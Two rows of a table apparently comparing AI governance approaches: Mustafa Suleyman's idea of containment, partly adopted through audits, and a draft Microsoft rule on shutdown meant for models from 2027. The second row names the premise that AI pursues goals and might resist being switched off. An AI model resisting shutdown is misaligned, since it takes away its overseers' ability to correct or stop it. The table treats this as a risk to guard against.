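| Suleyman's containment | That a technology is powerful and spreads easily | Partly adopted, for example in audits |
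| Microsoft's rule on shutdown | That AI pursues goals and might resist being switched off | A draft, meant to guide models from 2027 |
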